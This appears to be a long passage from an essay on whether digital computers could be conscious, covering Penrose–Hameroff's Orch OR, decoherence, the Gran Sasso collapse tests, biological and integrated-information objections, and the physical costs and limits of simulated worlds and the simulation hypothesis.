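If understanding is uncomputable, some law of physics must be too. Penrose thinks this law is hidden in quantum measurement. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change, leads to superpositions, or blends of alternatives. A measurement finds only one of the alternatives. Penrose believes that this collapse is a real event, missing from the equation, and that gravity is responsible for it. A mass curves the space and time around it, so a mass in a superposition of two places puts spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that this is unstable and lasts for a time of about

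τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If δρ is the difference in density at each point, then

E_G = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′)/|r − r′| d³r d³r′.

The physicist Lajos Diósi had suggested a similar formula earlier. For a uniform ball of mass M and radius R in two well-separated places at once, E_G is about 6GM²/(5R). A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would stay in both places for about 0.08 seconds. The time falls with the fifth power of the radius, so a droplet ten times wider would collapse to one place in less than a millionth of a second, while one ten times narrower would take about two hours. A single proton would take around ten million years. The formula would explain why we see quantum behaviour in particles but not in objects the size of a table.

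The collapse formula wouldn't make physics uncomputable, because it gives only the time of the collapse, not the outcome. If the outcome is random, as in standard quantum theory, a computer can imitate it with random numbers. Penrose's argument also needs his conjecture that an uncomputable rule selects the outcome. An experiment could confirm the formula without testing that conjecture.

Penrose's argument doesn't depend on discrete spacetime either. As a young physicist he expected physics to have a discrete basis. In 1967 he and Erwin Kronheimer published a paper on what are now called causal sets, and he invented spin networks, in which directions in space emerge from large numbers of discrete quantum spins. Discreteness became less important in his work as he developed twistor theory, which uses the continuous geometry of complex numbers. By 2012 he would say only that a discrete picture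 of the Planck scale "might" be correct. He remarked that a discrete universe would suit computation better than a continuous one, so evidence for a smallest grain would not help his case.

### Microtubules and decoherence

In most matter, random disturbances from the surroundings would hide any effect of the new law. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain avoids this inside microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many molecules of the protein tubulin enter a shared superposition and collapse together, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness.

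McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, explains how Penrose and Hameroff estimated the number of tubulin molecules their theory requires. They took the collapse time to be 25 milliseconds, from brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second, which requires an energy E_G of about 4 × 10^-33 joules. They also assumed that the two alternatives differ by the radius of a carbon nucleus, 2.5 × 10^-15 metres, so reaching that energy takes about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. If one in a thousand of a neuron's billion tubulins takes part, these come from about 20,000 neurons. The theory combines quantum theory and gravity, but the displacement it relies on is about 10^20 Planck lengths.

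The usual objection is decoherence, the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings. If an ion is in two places at once and a water molecule bounces off it, the molecule's path depends on where the ion was. One such collision destroys the superposition for practical purposes. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, first applied this to a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then each be on both sides of the cell membrane at once. A collision involving any one of them would destroy the superposition, so it would last only about 10^-20 seconds.

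For microtubules, Tegmark considered a moving kink in the pattern of electric charge along the tube, in a superposition of two positions. He estimated its lifetime as

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT)/(Nq²s),

where ε₀ is the electric constant, a is the distance to the nearest ion outside, m is that ion's mass, N is the number of charges in the kink, q is the charge of an electron and s is the distance between the two positions. With about a thousand charges and a separation of 24 nanometres, the result is around 10^-13 seconds. Thoughts and movements take a hundredth of a second or more, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system.

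Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed about neurons but objected that nobody had proposed the kink model. In Orch OR, the superposed positions are separated by about the width of an atomic nucleus. Using this distance for s makes the lifetime about ten million times longer. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's electric dipole, which exerts a weaker force at a distance, and accounted for water weakening electric forces. These changes brought the estimate to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. If a gel of the protein actin and layers of ordered water keep other ions further away, it rises to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds, which is long enough for Orch OR.

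They were right that Tegmark had analysed a different model, but their own estimate uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while Orch OR needs twenty billion tubulins in the same superposition. If separate ions disturb each tubulin independently, the superposition's lifetime in this type of model is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins, or about 140,000. Even the most favourable estimate then drops below a microsecond.

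Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find. This problem is less serious than it appears, because the formula was meant only for a warm brain. Tegmark assumed that the outside ion's position was as definite as the uncertainty principle allows at body temperature, so the formula overestimates how long the superposition would last.

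Isolation creates another difficulty. A quantum state that affects thought must at some point interact with neurons, and Tegmark argued that this contact would destroy it. Hagan and colleagues suggest that isolation and contact alternate, with the gel isolating the microtubules while they compute, then turning to liquid to let the result out. This would avoid the contradiction, but only if the isolation works.

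### The Gran Sasso experiment

Penrose's formula gives how long a superposition lasts but doesn't describe how it collapses. Diósi supplied a full theory, in which a random field continually disturbs the motion of every particle. Charged particles radiate when they accelerate, so under this theory ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

The brightness depends on R₀, the length over which each particle's mass is spread out in the theory. Some spreading is necessary because a point mass would make E_G infinite, and every superposition would collapse instantly. Penrose suggested setting R₀ to the natural blur in the position of each atomic nucleus, which leaves nothing to adjust. In a cold germanium crystal, this blur is about 5 × 10^-12 metres.

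Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the glow with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead stops nearly all cosmic rays. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in their chosen energy range, where they expected 506 from known radioactivity. Diósi's theory with Penrose's value of R₀ predicts roughly 140,000 more. The experiment therefore excluded this combination and showed that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10^-11 metres if Diósi's theory is true.

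Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, report that the dark-matter detector XENONnT has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10^-10 metres. They also explain that, contrary to common belief, the 2021 result didn't refute gravitational collapse in general. Penrose's formula predicts no radiation by itself, so the experiment didn't test it. Other theories of how collapse happens also remain viable, including some in which the random field has little power at high frequencies. Diósi and some of the original experimenters co-wrote the paper, which makes its assessment more credible.

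The result rules out an easy way of completing Orch OR. A larger R₀ reduces the radiation, but it also reduces E_G, so collapse takes longer unless more tubulins take part. McQueen cites a calculation that a collapse within 25 milliseconds would then need 4 × 10^23 tubulins in 4 × 10^17 neurons, as many neurons as several million brains contain. The result doesn't rule out Penrose's own version, because he thinks collapse acts backwards in time. After the collapse, the particle has always been in roughly one place, so nothing jolts it and it doesn't radiate.

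McQueen thinks it is reasonable for Penrose to wait for better concepts before writing down exact equations, since the precise theories have all had problems. But until those equations exist, few experiments can count against the theory. The direct test would put a tiny mirror into a superposition and check whether it collapses when the theory predicts, but nobody has yet isolated a mirror well enough.

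### Evidence from anaesthetics

Most of the recent evidence comes from anaesthetics, because they remove consciousness while leaving much other brain activity intact. Wiest (2025) argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules, as Orch OR predicts. Rats that received epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, were harder to anaesthetise with isoflurane. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, another study has broadly replicated this result with different drugs.

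These experiments suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but not that quantum effects are involved. Microtubules are also tracks for transporting material inside neurons, so stabilising them could affect a rat's response through ordinary chemistry. A more specific prediction is that anaesthetics should weaken quantum signals in microtubules in proportion to their potency. According to the same review, only computer modelling has shown such a correlation so far.

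*The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* cites results in which anaesthetics dampened the spread of energy along microtubules. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics also reduce the cooperative light emission that Kurian's estimates rely on, and whether the effect grows with the dose and disappears once the drug is gone. A positive result would be interesting, but these optical effects last billionths of a second or less, while Orch OR needs a superposition that lasts 25 milliseconds.

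Wiest goes further and cites evidence of an entangled state in the living human brain that varies with consciousness and with performance on memory tasks. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, however, finds no good evidence for long-lived quantum states in microtubules at body temperature and no demonstration that microtubules carry out quantum processing in a living organism. The sceptical view is better supported because the gap in time is still so large.

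Even if Orch OR were correct, it wouldn't rule out every conscious machine. Penrose believes that brains produce consciousness through laws that apply throughout the universe, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses those laws too, though it wouldn't be a digital computer.

### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Aaronson doubts Penrose's physics but raises the possibility that a brain can't be copied. Anyone can copy a program, run it again from the start or move it to a different machine, but nobody can do this with a brain. If the important details of a brain are quantum, copying it will always be impossible, because the no-cloning theorem rules out any process that copies an unknown quantum state. Quantum teleportation could send the state of a brain to Mars, but only by destroying the original state on Earth.

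Aaronson therefore asks whether a conscious being must not only compute but also amplify microscopic details, which nothing has measured or recorded since the early universe, into large events such as decisions. An ordinary program doesn't do this, because its designers prevent microscopic details from affecting it.

This proposal depends on fine physical detail, but a finite grain wouldn't refute it, because the no-cloning theorem applies even to a single qubit, which has only two perfectly distinguishable states. A Turing machine could calculate everything the qubit might do and still be unable to copy the particular state the qubit is in.

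The proposal is more convincing about identity and free will than about experience. If nobody can copy a person's quantum state, a program based on a brain scan might not be that person, and nobody could use it to predict exactly what the person will do. But the program might still feel something. An engineer could also connect a digital computer to a detector that amplifies quantum events, and it would be strange if that gave the computer a mind. Aaronson presents the idea as an open question, and he thinks anyone who denies consciousness to a machine that behaves like a person should have to identify the physical difference that matters.

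### Chaos and analogue signals

Some critics say that digital machines lack continuity. Campero and colleagues describe an argument by Landgrebe and Smith that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between the brain, the body and the environment. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly. Engineers design computers to suppress such differences, and a program can only approximate the equations that govern a chaotic system.

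Penrose shares some of this concern. A weather simulation can produce plausible weather, but chaos prevents it from predicting the actual weather. He accepts, however, that chaos may not be an obstacle if a plausible outcome is enough. It is enough for a machine mind, which doesn't have to think exactly what a particular person would have thought. Chalmers uses noise to argue for the same conclusion about a simulated brain.

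Another argument is that the brain computes, but in an analogue way. In the sense of smell, for example, the exact timing of a neuron's pulses may carry information that their average rate does not. But a digital computer can record those times to any useful precision. Anyone making this argument therefore has to claim that the analogue method matters in itself, not only for what it achieves.

Consciousness could require analogue representation without requiring infinite detail. According to the philosopher Corey Maley, a device is analogue if it represents a larger quantity by having physically more of something. An hourglass is analogue in this sense because the sand at the bottom increases as time passes, even though the sand consists of separate grains. A digital clock represents time with numerals, and the numeral 9 isn't physically larger than the numeral 2. If consciousness requires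 analogue representation, a digital computer can't be conscious, however precise its numbers are. But an engineer could build an analogue machine from finitely many parts, and nobody has shown why representing things this way should make a difference to experience.

### Living brains

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A living thing has to keep its temperature, chemistry and energy supply within narrow limits or die. Seth thinks this need shapes the brain at every level, from whole organs down to the chemistry inside cells, and that experience arises from it. If so, there is no dividing line between the mind's "software" and its "hardware". Seth considers conscious AI unlikely if AI develops as it is developing now, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

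All the beings we know to be conscious are alive, which gives this view some support. But they are also all made of cells and share a common ancestor, so we can't tell from this which feature matters. Seth's case relies on showing how regulating a body could produce feelings. Even if body regulation does produce them, a robot that had to maintain its own body might have them too, and Seth doesn't exclude this.

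The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a related point about Chalmers's thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips. A neuron responds to many chemicals, in ways that vary along its length and depend on its history. It also keeps changing its connections and how much neurotransmitter it releases. A chip that did all of this would have to be chemically very similar to a neuron. Campero and colleagues use the example of a silicon-based creature, which would breathe out sand in our atmosphere, to show how much materials matter.

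Cao's objection weakens an argument for functionalism without showing that functionalism is false. Someone could still simulate a whole brain without connecting a chip to a living neuron. The simulation would represent the chemicals instead of responding to real ones, and the objection doesn't settle whether that is enough for a mind.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, one of Campero's co-authors, accept that the mind is a form of computation but deny it is the kind digital computers perform. They call their view biological computationalism and attribute three features to the brain's computation. It combines discrete events, such as neurons firing, with continuous changes, such as shifting voltages and chemical concentrations. Its levels can't be separated, because activity across the whole brain and processes inside cells affect each other. The brain's limited energy supply influences how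 it computes, so metabolism is part of the computation as well as its power source.

On this view, a better program would not make a conventional computer conscious, but a new kind of machine with the right physical organisation might be conscious. The view's weakness is that a digital computer can simulate all three features, including the effects of an energy shortage. Milinkovic and Aru would answer that simulating the features isn't the same as having them.

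None of these biological arguments depends on space or time having a fine grain. They concern cells and molecules, and even a molecule one nanometre wide is about 6 × 10^25 Planck lengths across. Their strength would be the same if matter were infinitely divisible.

### Simulating and instantiating experience

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a general argument that simulating experience differs from having it. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and somebody has to decide which ranges count as 0 and 1 and what the symbols stand for. He concludes that computation is a description that a conscious observer gives to a physical process. It presupposes a mind, so it can't create one. In his view, a computer can simulate experience, but a system would need the right physical make-up to have it.

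Campero and colleagues illustrate the argument with a device that has two inputs and one output. The output is 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the device computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts means 0 and 0 volts means 1, the same device computes OR. Nothing inside the device determines which labelling is correct.

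A functionalist can reply that the labels don't matter. The device's pattern of cause and effect is the same under both descriptions, and Chalmers's version of functionalism is about that pattern. The division into two voltage ranges isn't arbitrary, because the next component on the chip responds in the same way to every voltage within a range, whether or not anyone observes it.

This reply answers the claim that computation exists only in an observer's interpretation, but it doesn't prove that the right pattern of cause and effect produces experience, so Lerchner can still say that a pattern is not enough. Tarlacı, summarising Penrose's classification of the possible positions, attributes a similar view to the philosopher John Searle, that computing can simulate consciousness but not create it. Searle held that the biological powers of the brain make the difference. Aaronson objects that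 this restates the problem, like explaining a sleeping pill by its power to cause sleep. Lerchner avoids tying consciousness to biology, but he too must explain which physical make-up matters and why.

Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and measures this with a number called Φ (phi). Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small networks, each made of three on-off units. All three count to eight in the same way and pass through matching sequences of states, but their internal connections differ, and one has a Φ of zero for the network as a whole. According to the theory, two systems can therefore do exactly the same thing while only one is conscious. Supporters say that conventional computers score very low whatever program they run, because a few central components control everything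 else.

The example shows that an argument against digital minds doesn't have to rely on fine detail, because each of these networks has only eight states. The theory remains controversial. Its conclusion about a machine depends on the machine's physical wiring, so a computer wired differently could have a high Φ.

### Which arguments depend on fine grain

The table sorts the arguments by the kind of detail they need and by their force. Campero and colleagues rated the arguments from Gödel, quantum processes, chaos, analogue processing, biological complexity and integrated information. The other ratings apply their definitions to arguments they did not rate.

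| Argument | Physical detail it needs | Degree of force |
|---|---|---|
| Tarlacı's metaphysical essence | none | 3 |
| Penrose's uncomputable understanding | a new law, at any scale | 3 |
| Quantum processes in microtubules, without an uncomputable law | displacements the size of a nucleus | 1, or 3 if quantum computers don't count as digital |
| Aaronson's uncopyable states | exact quantum states | 1 |
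| Chaos | unlimited precision | 3 |
| Analogue processing | none below the brain's own signals | 3 |
| Seth's biological naturalism | cells and molecules | 2 |
| Milinkovic and Aru's biological computationalism | cells and molecules | 2, or 3 for conventional computers |
| Lerchner's simulation and instantiation | none | 1 |
| Integrated information theory | none beyond the system's own parts | 3 |

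Lerchner denies that any program could produce experience, but his objection fits the definition of degree 1 because he allows that an artificial system might be conscious through its physical make-up. Seth's rating depends on how strictly he means his claim that a conscious system must be alive. If being alive is essential and no computer could be alive, his objection rises to degree 3.

If the Planck-Turing limit is true, it rules out the version of the argument from chaos that requires unlimited precision, because a brain with finitely many distinguishable states has no infinitely fine differences for chaos to amplify. The limit also conflicts with Penrose's uncomputable law, but only because it assumes computable laws as well as a finite grain. The other arguments are compatible with the limit.

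Most degree 3 objections also exclude less than they seem to, because they concern only digital hardware. Campero and colleagues note that an argument against digital consciousness may not apply to neuromorphic machines, whose circuits imitate the physical workings of neurons. Of the degree 3 arguments in the table, only Tarlacı's would exclude every machine anyone could build.

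## Minds in simulated worlds

If a digital machine can have a mind, the mind might live in a world that runs on the same machine. This is the second kind of microcosm, a small world inside a computer. It takes all its memory and running time from its host, the world that contains the computer, so it has to be smaller, coarser or slower than the host. These limits make it impractical to simulate a whole universe, but they are a much less serious obstacle to simulating a mind.

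### How deep simulations can nest

Suppose the host consists of H cells, each with the same finite memory. Storing and updating one simulated cell takes k host cells, and each simulated step takes m host steps. Even if the whole host is one computer, it can run a world of at most H/k cells, which advances once every m host steps. If the inhabitants turn all of that world into a computer of the same kind, the world inside it has H/k² cells and advances once every m² host steps. The nth simulated world has H/kⁿ cells and advances once every mⁿ host steps.

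For example, if the host has 10^12 cells, k = 100 and m = 1,000, the first simulated world has 10^10 cells, the second 10^8 and the third 10^6. If a computer needs at least a million cells, the third world is the last that can contain one. Each step of that world takes a billion host steps.

A designer can choose between a small world and a coarse one. With k = 1,000, the simulation can cover a thousandth of the host's volume in full detail, or the whole volume with cells ten times as wide. Compression helps if the simulated world is orderly, since a short program can describe an empty sky. But no method can compress every possible state, because there are fewer short strings of bits than long ones.

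The nesting ends only if H is finite. If one cell could store a number with endless decimals, it could hold the contents of two cells by alternating their digits, so that 0.111... and 0.222... became 0.1212.... Each world could then contain another just as detailed. The Planck-Turing limit rules this out by making information finite.

In practice, time limits the nesting before memory does. By Aaronson's figure, the observable universe is equivalent to about 10^122 qubits. With k and m both 1,000, 35 levels would fit before the worlds became too small to store 10^15 bits, about as much as a brain's synapses store. But one second at the sixth level would take 10^18 seconds outside, more than twice the present age of the universe. Preposterous Universe's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016) argues that nested simulations lose resolution, so there must be a lowest level whose inhabitants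 can't simulate realistic civilisations.

### N atoms and N+1 atoms

Gingell (1999), in *Re: Tough questions*, a message to an online mailing list, suggested that there must be "some smallest unit of matter capable of doing computation", an idea close to the Planck-Turing limit. Gingell argued that N atoms can't simulate N+1 atoms perfectly and in real time. If they could, they could simulate themselves and have one atom's worth of computing power left over. The simulated atoms could do the same, and so on forever, so a finite amount of matter would provide unlimited computing power. Gingell concluded that a computer in a world with our physics must be at least as big as our universe to simulate it in real time.

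Counting states supports this. If each atom has s distinguishable states, N atoms have s^N combined states and N+1 atoms have s times as many, so the smaller system can't represent every state of the larger one. The condition about real time still matters. A world that starts simply and follows a fixed rule has a short description, so a computer could save memory by recalculating any part of it from the beginning when needed, but this would take vastly longer.

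In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) concluded that a computer can simulate the whole universe that contains it, including itself, which looks like the opposite conclusion. Wolpert divides a universe into a computer, whose memory can always grow, and surroundings with finitely many states. The result requires that a Turing machine can calculate how the universe changes and that the universe can contain a universal computer.

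Wolpert uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to avoid an infinite regress in which the computer must simulate a computer simulating a computer, and so on. Kleene proved that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program does exactly what the procedure would do with that program's own text. If the procedure calculates the state of the universe at time t when the computer starts with a given program, the theorem guarantees a program that calculates the state, at time t, of the universe in which it is running.

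The computer can only finish describing the state at time t after t has passed. Otherwise, its memory at t would have to contain a description of both the surroundings and the memory itself, so it would be longer than itself. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer records the initial state of its surroundings and then only counts until t. This makes its own state at t easy to write down, and it then calculates the state of its surroundings at t. Wolpert concedes that this is a mild form of cheating, and gives another version in which the computer calculates throughout.

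The two results are compatible because Gingell's atoms are fixed in number and must run as fast as what they simulate, while Wolpert's computer can add memory and run slower. Wolpert says that self-simulation refutes the idea that each level of simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above. This is true of which problems a level can solve with unlimited memory and time, but it doesn't apply in a universe where total memory is limited, as it seems to be if the expansion keeps accelerating. Wolpert also leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem prevents self-simulation in a quantum universe.

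### Computing only what the inhabitants notice

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors, almost none of those that can do it choose to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, also by Bostrom, includes the objection that nobody could compute an entire universe.

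Bostrom replies that a simulator has to compute only enough to stop the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. It can model the inside of the Earth roughly and fill in the atoms under a microscope when somebody looks. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* compares this to a video game that draws only the parts of a scene the player can see.

This greatly reduces the computation required. Gwern's *Simulation Inferences* quotes Bostrom's rough estimate that simulating a world would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and compares it with Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. That computer could run at least 500 trillion such simulations every second. The Colossus 2 data centre, at its peak speed, would take between about 20,000 and 20 million years to run one.

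Filling in details on demand also takes memory, because the details have to stay consistent. A geologist who drills into a hill must find rock that fits every earlier survey. But by Knight's estimate of what one person senses, eight billion people take in only about 2.4 × 10^16 bits per second, or 8 × 10^25 bits in a century, which is less than it takes to specify the exact arrangement of the molecules in one brain.

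Bostrom's reply assumes computational functionalism, since otherwise the program might have no inhabitants to notice anything. Its other assumptions about experience depend on where the simulation leaves out detail. If experience depends only on the brain, the program can leave out details of the surroundings that never affect anyone's brain, such as the atoms of a rock on the far side of the Moon, without changing anyone's experience.

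Leaving detail out of the simulated brain is riskier, because it could remove the unnoticed parts of experience that Lee thinks might exist. It is safer to simulate the brain in fine detail and its surroundings coarsely.

### What simulating the Earth would cost

The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated how many bits and how much energy it would take to simulate the physical world in much more detail. He calculated the number of bits from the Bekenstein bound, and the energy from Landauer's minimum for erasing that many bits at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space.

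| Simulated system | Finest detail | Bits | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10^-23 m | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 |

The energy needed for the whole universe is about 3 × 10^30 times the energy it contains. The Earth at full resolution would need energy comparable to the mass-energy of a globular cluster, a dense ball of several hundred thousand stars. Vazza adds that the simulator would need roughly the same amount again at every step.

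The low-resolution Earth would need only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but the simulation would run too slowly. Vazza chose the resolution by asking what physicists have measured. Earthquake waves reveal no details of the deep interior smaller than about 100 kilometres, so a simulator could model it very coarsely. But neutrinos from space pass through the planet, and detectors have recorded one with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres. Light crosses that distance in 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds, so the program would need about 2.4 × 10^31 steps for each simulated second. A black hole just large enough to store the data could perform 8 × 10^15 to 5.6 × 10^17 operations per bit per second. One simulated second would therefore take between about 1.4 million and 95 million years.

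Vazza is right about the whole universe, if only because nothing inside it could hold a complete copy of it and leave room for anything else. The estimates for the Earth are much less reliable. The Bekenstein bound is only a maximum. The Earth's ordinary entropy, at about 2,000 joules per kelvin for each kilogram of hot rock and iron, is around 10^51 bits, about 10^24 times smaller than the full-resolution figure. Vazza got the low-resolution figure by reducing the bound in proportion to the area of a grid cell, but the formula for the bound doesn't include a cell size.

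The energy figures also assume that the computer erases its whole memory at every step. Vazza excludes reversible computing because correcting errors requires some erasing, but a computer that makes few errors needs to erase very little. Running the low-resolution Earth in real time would take at least 10^66 watts by Vazza's method, or the mass of six billion billion Suns turned into energy every second. Margolus and Levitin's limit requires only that the computer contain the mass-energy of about 37 Suns, which it need not use up, though even that computer is unlikely to be built.

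The assumption that matters most for Bostrom's reply is that the program has to compute the neutrino's whole path through the Earth, when it could simply produce the detector's reading. Vazza allows this shortcut for astronomy, where the simulator could give astronomers fake data with a modest amount of computation, but gives no reason why neutrino detectors should be different. The result is also very sensitive to the time step. With steps of 10^-20 seconds, close to the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, Vazza finds that one simulated second takes between 40 seconds and about three hours to compute.

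Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they call Vazza's paper technically impressive but say it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom never proposed computing the Earth's interior down to a neutrino's wavelength.

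Vazza accepts that a universe with different constants of nature might be able to simulate this one. He randomly generated a million universes, varying six constants over 40 orders of magnitude each, and found some combinations that allowed the low-resolution simulation of Earth to run in real time on the equivalent of one nuclear reactor's power.

### Looking for the simulator's grid

A simulator who did compute the physics everywhere might leave traces. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) starts from existing simulations of the strong nuclear force, which replace space and time with a grid a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres). The computation required grows with the fifth power of the grid's width and falls with the sixth power of its spacing. Halving the spacing therefore takes 64 times as much computation, which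 gives simulators a strong reason to use the coarsest grid that works.

On a grid with spacing b, no wave can be shorter than 2b, which limits a particle's energy to roughly ħc/b. The most energetic cosmic rays reach around 10^20 electronvolts, so the spacing can't be much more than 10^-27 metres. Gamma-ray timing gives about the same limit for a plain grid.

If the spacing were close to this value, the grid would set the maximum energy of cosmic rays. This maximum would depend on a ray's direction, because a cubic grid looks different along its edges and its diagonals. The most energetic cosmic rays would then form a cubic pattern across the sky. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in space, still lists this pattern as something to look for.

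If the grid is much finer, few protons would reach the energy at which it mattered, because protons above about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts lose energy when they collide with the microwave background. A grid at the Planck length would therefore leave no visible pattern.

Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In the data they used, its magnetism differed slightly from the predicted value. A grid with a spacing of about 5 × 10^-24 metres could produce such a difference, but cosmic ray observations already rule out a grid that coarse.

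These tests assume a cubic grid and a simulator who uses the simplest equations. Physicists already know how to adjust their equations to cancel many of the errors that a grid causes, and Beane and colleagues expect all but the earliest universe simulations to include such corrections. A cubic pattern would be important evidence that space is discrete, but it would not show that anyone is simulating us, because a natural grid could produce the same pattern.

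### The argument from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer, however powerful, could simulate our universe. They treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. If the axioms are consistent and can express arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem they cannot prove some true statements. Faizal and colleagues take these statements to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that a complete theory needs an additional source of truths that no algorithm could list, and that a simulation would leave those truths out because it runs an algorithm.

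The main objection is that simulating a world doesn't require proving everything about it. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* reduces the dispute to whether limits on deciding questions imply limits on executing a program, and they don't. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually die out, but any laptop can calculate the next generation. Kreinovich (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, had already pointed out that physicists want to predict particular events, whereas Gödel's theorem limits what they can prove about general statements.

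The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that a system of axioms can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain level. Faizal and colleagues also rely on this theorem, but they wrongly take it to mean that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. A sentence stating that a random billion-digit string equals itself, with the string written out in full, is as complex as the string but trivial to prove. The theorem also doesn't prevent a computer from storing the state of a black hole, because a computer can store and print a string even if the string's complexity can't be proved.

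The final step assumes what it should prove, because Faizal and colleagues define their extra source of truths as non-algorithmic and then say that nature contains it. Their evidence is that many questions in physics are undecidable, but the results they cite concern general questions about whole classes of systems, often infinitely large ones. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) objects that an appeal to "non-algorithmic understanding" is no longer physics. Khan, in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026), considers the work important, but has written earlier papers on the same theme with Faizal.

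Popular Science's *Why we (probably) aren't living in a computer simulation* quotes another objection, from Vopson and Moreno, that such proofs only calculate the resources a simulation would need under our universe's physics. This is a good reply to Vazza, but Faizal and colleagues' argument is about logic rather than resources. A host universe with different physics would escape their argument only if it could compute things that no Turing machine can.

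Faizal and colleagues draw on Penrose's argument, and theirs adds little to it about minds. If Penrose is wrong about the brain, a universe with undecidable features could still contain brains that a computer can simulate.

### What a simulated mind needs

A simulated mind would not notice that its world was slow. If a computer takes a million years to calculate one second, the inhabitants' thoughts slow down along with their clocks, so the second still feels like a second to them. Slowness matters only if they have to interact with someone outside the simulation, or if the host runs out of energy before they have lived very long.

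Whether coarseness matters depends on how the minds are built. A programmer could build the inhabitants out of the world's own cells, as our brains are built of atoms, and the world would then have to be at least as fine as the processes that brains rely on. Alternatively, the programmer could run each mind as a separate program and use the world only to supply its sensory input. Such a world could be as simple as a chessboard without making the mind any simpler. Storing eight billion minds separately would take about 2 × 10^25 bits, at Knight's figure for the synapses, while Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs nearly 10^26 times as many.

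The inhabitants of a simulated world might discover a smallest length there, but it would be the size of the program's grid cells, and they could not infer the host world's smallest length from it. The cell size would not necessarily limit their experience, since their minds could run on a different part of the computer.

Wolpert raises a harder case for functionalists, a simulated world run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If the key were lost, the world's history would look like random noise from outside, but Wolpert holds that its inhabitants would notice nothing unusual. That follows if experience depends only on which function the computer calculates. Chalmers's version of functionalism also requires the computer to reproduce the brain's pattern of cause and effect, and encryption may destroy that pattern by spreading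 each simulated neuron across many encrypted numbers. The program could then calculate every detail of the inhabitants' brains and behavior without giving them any experience.
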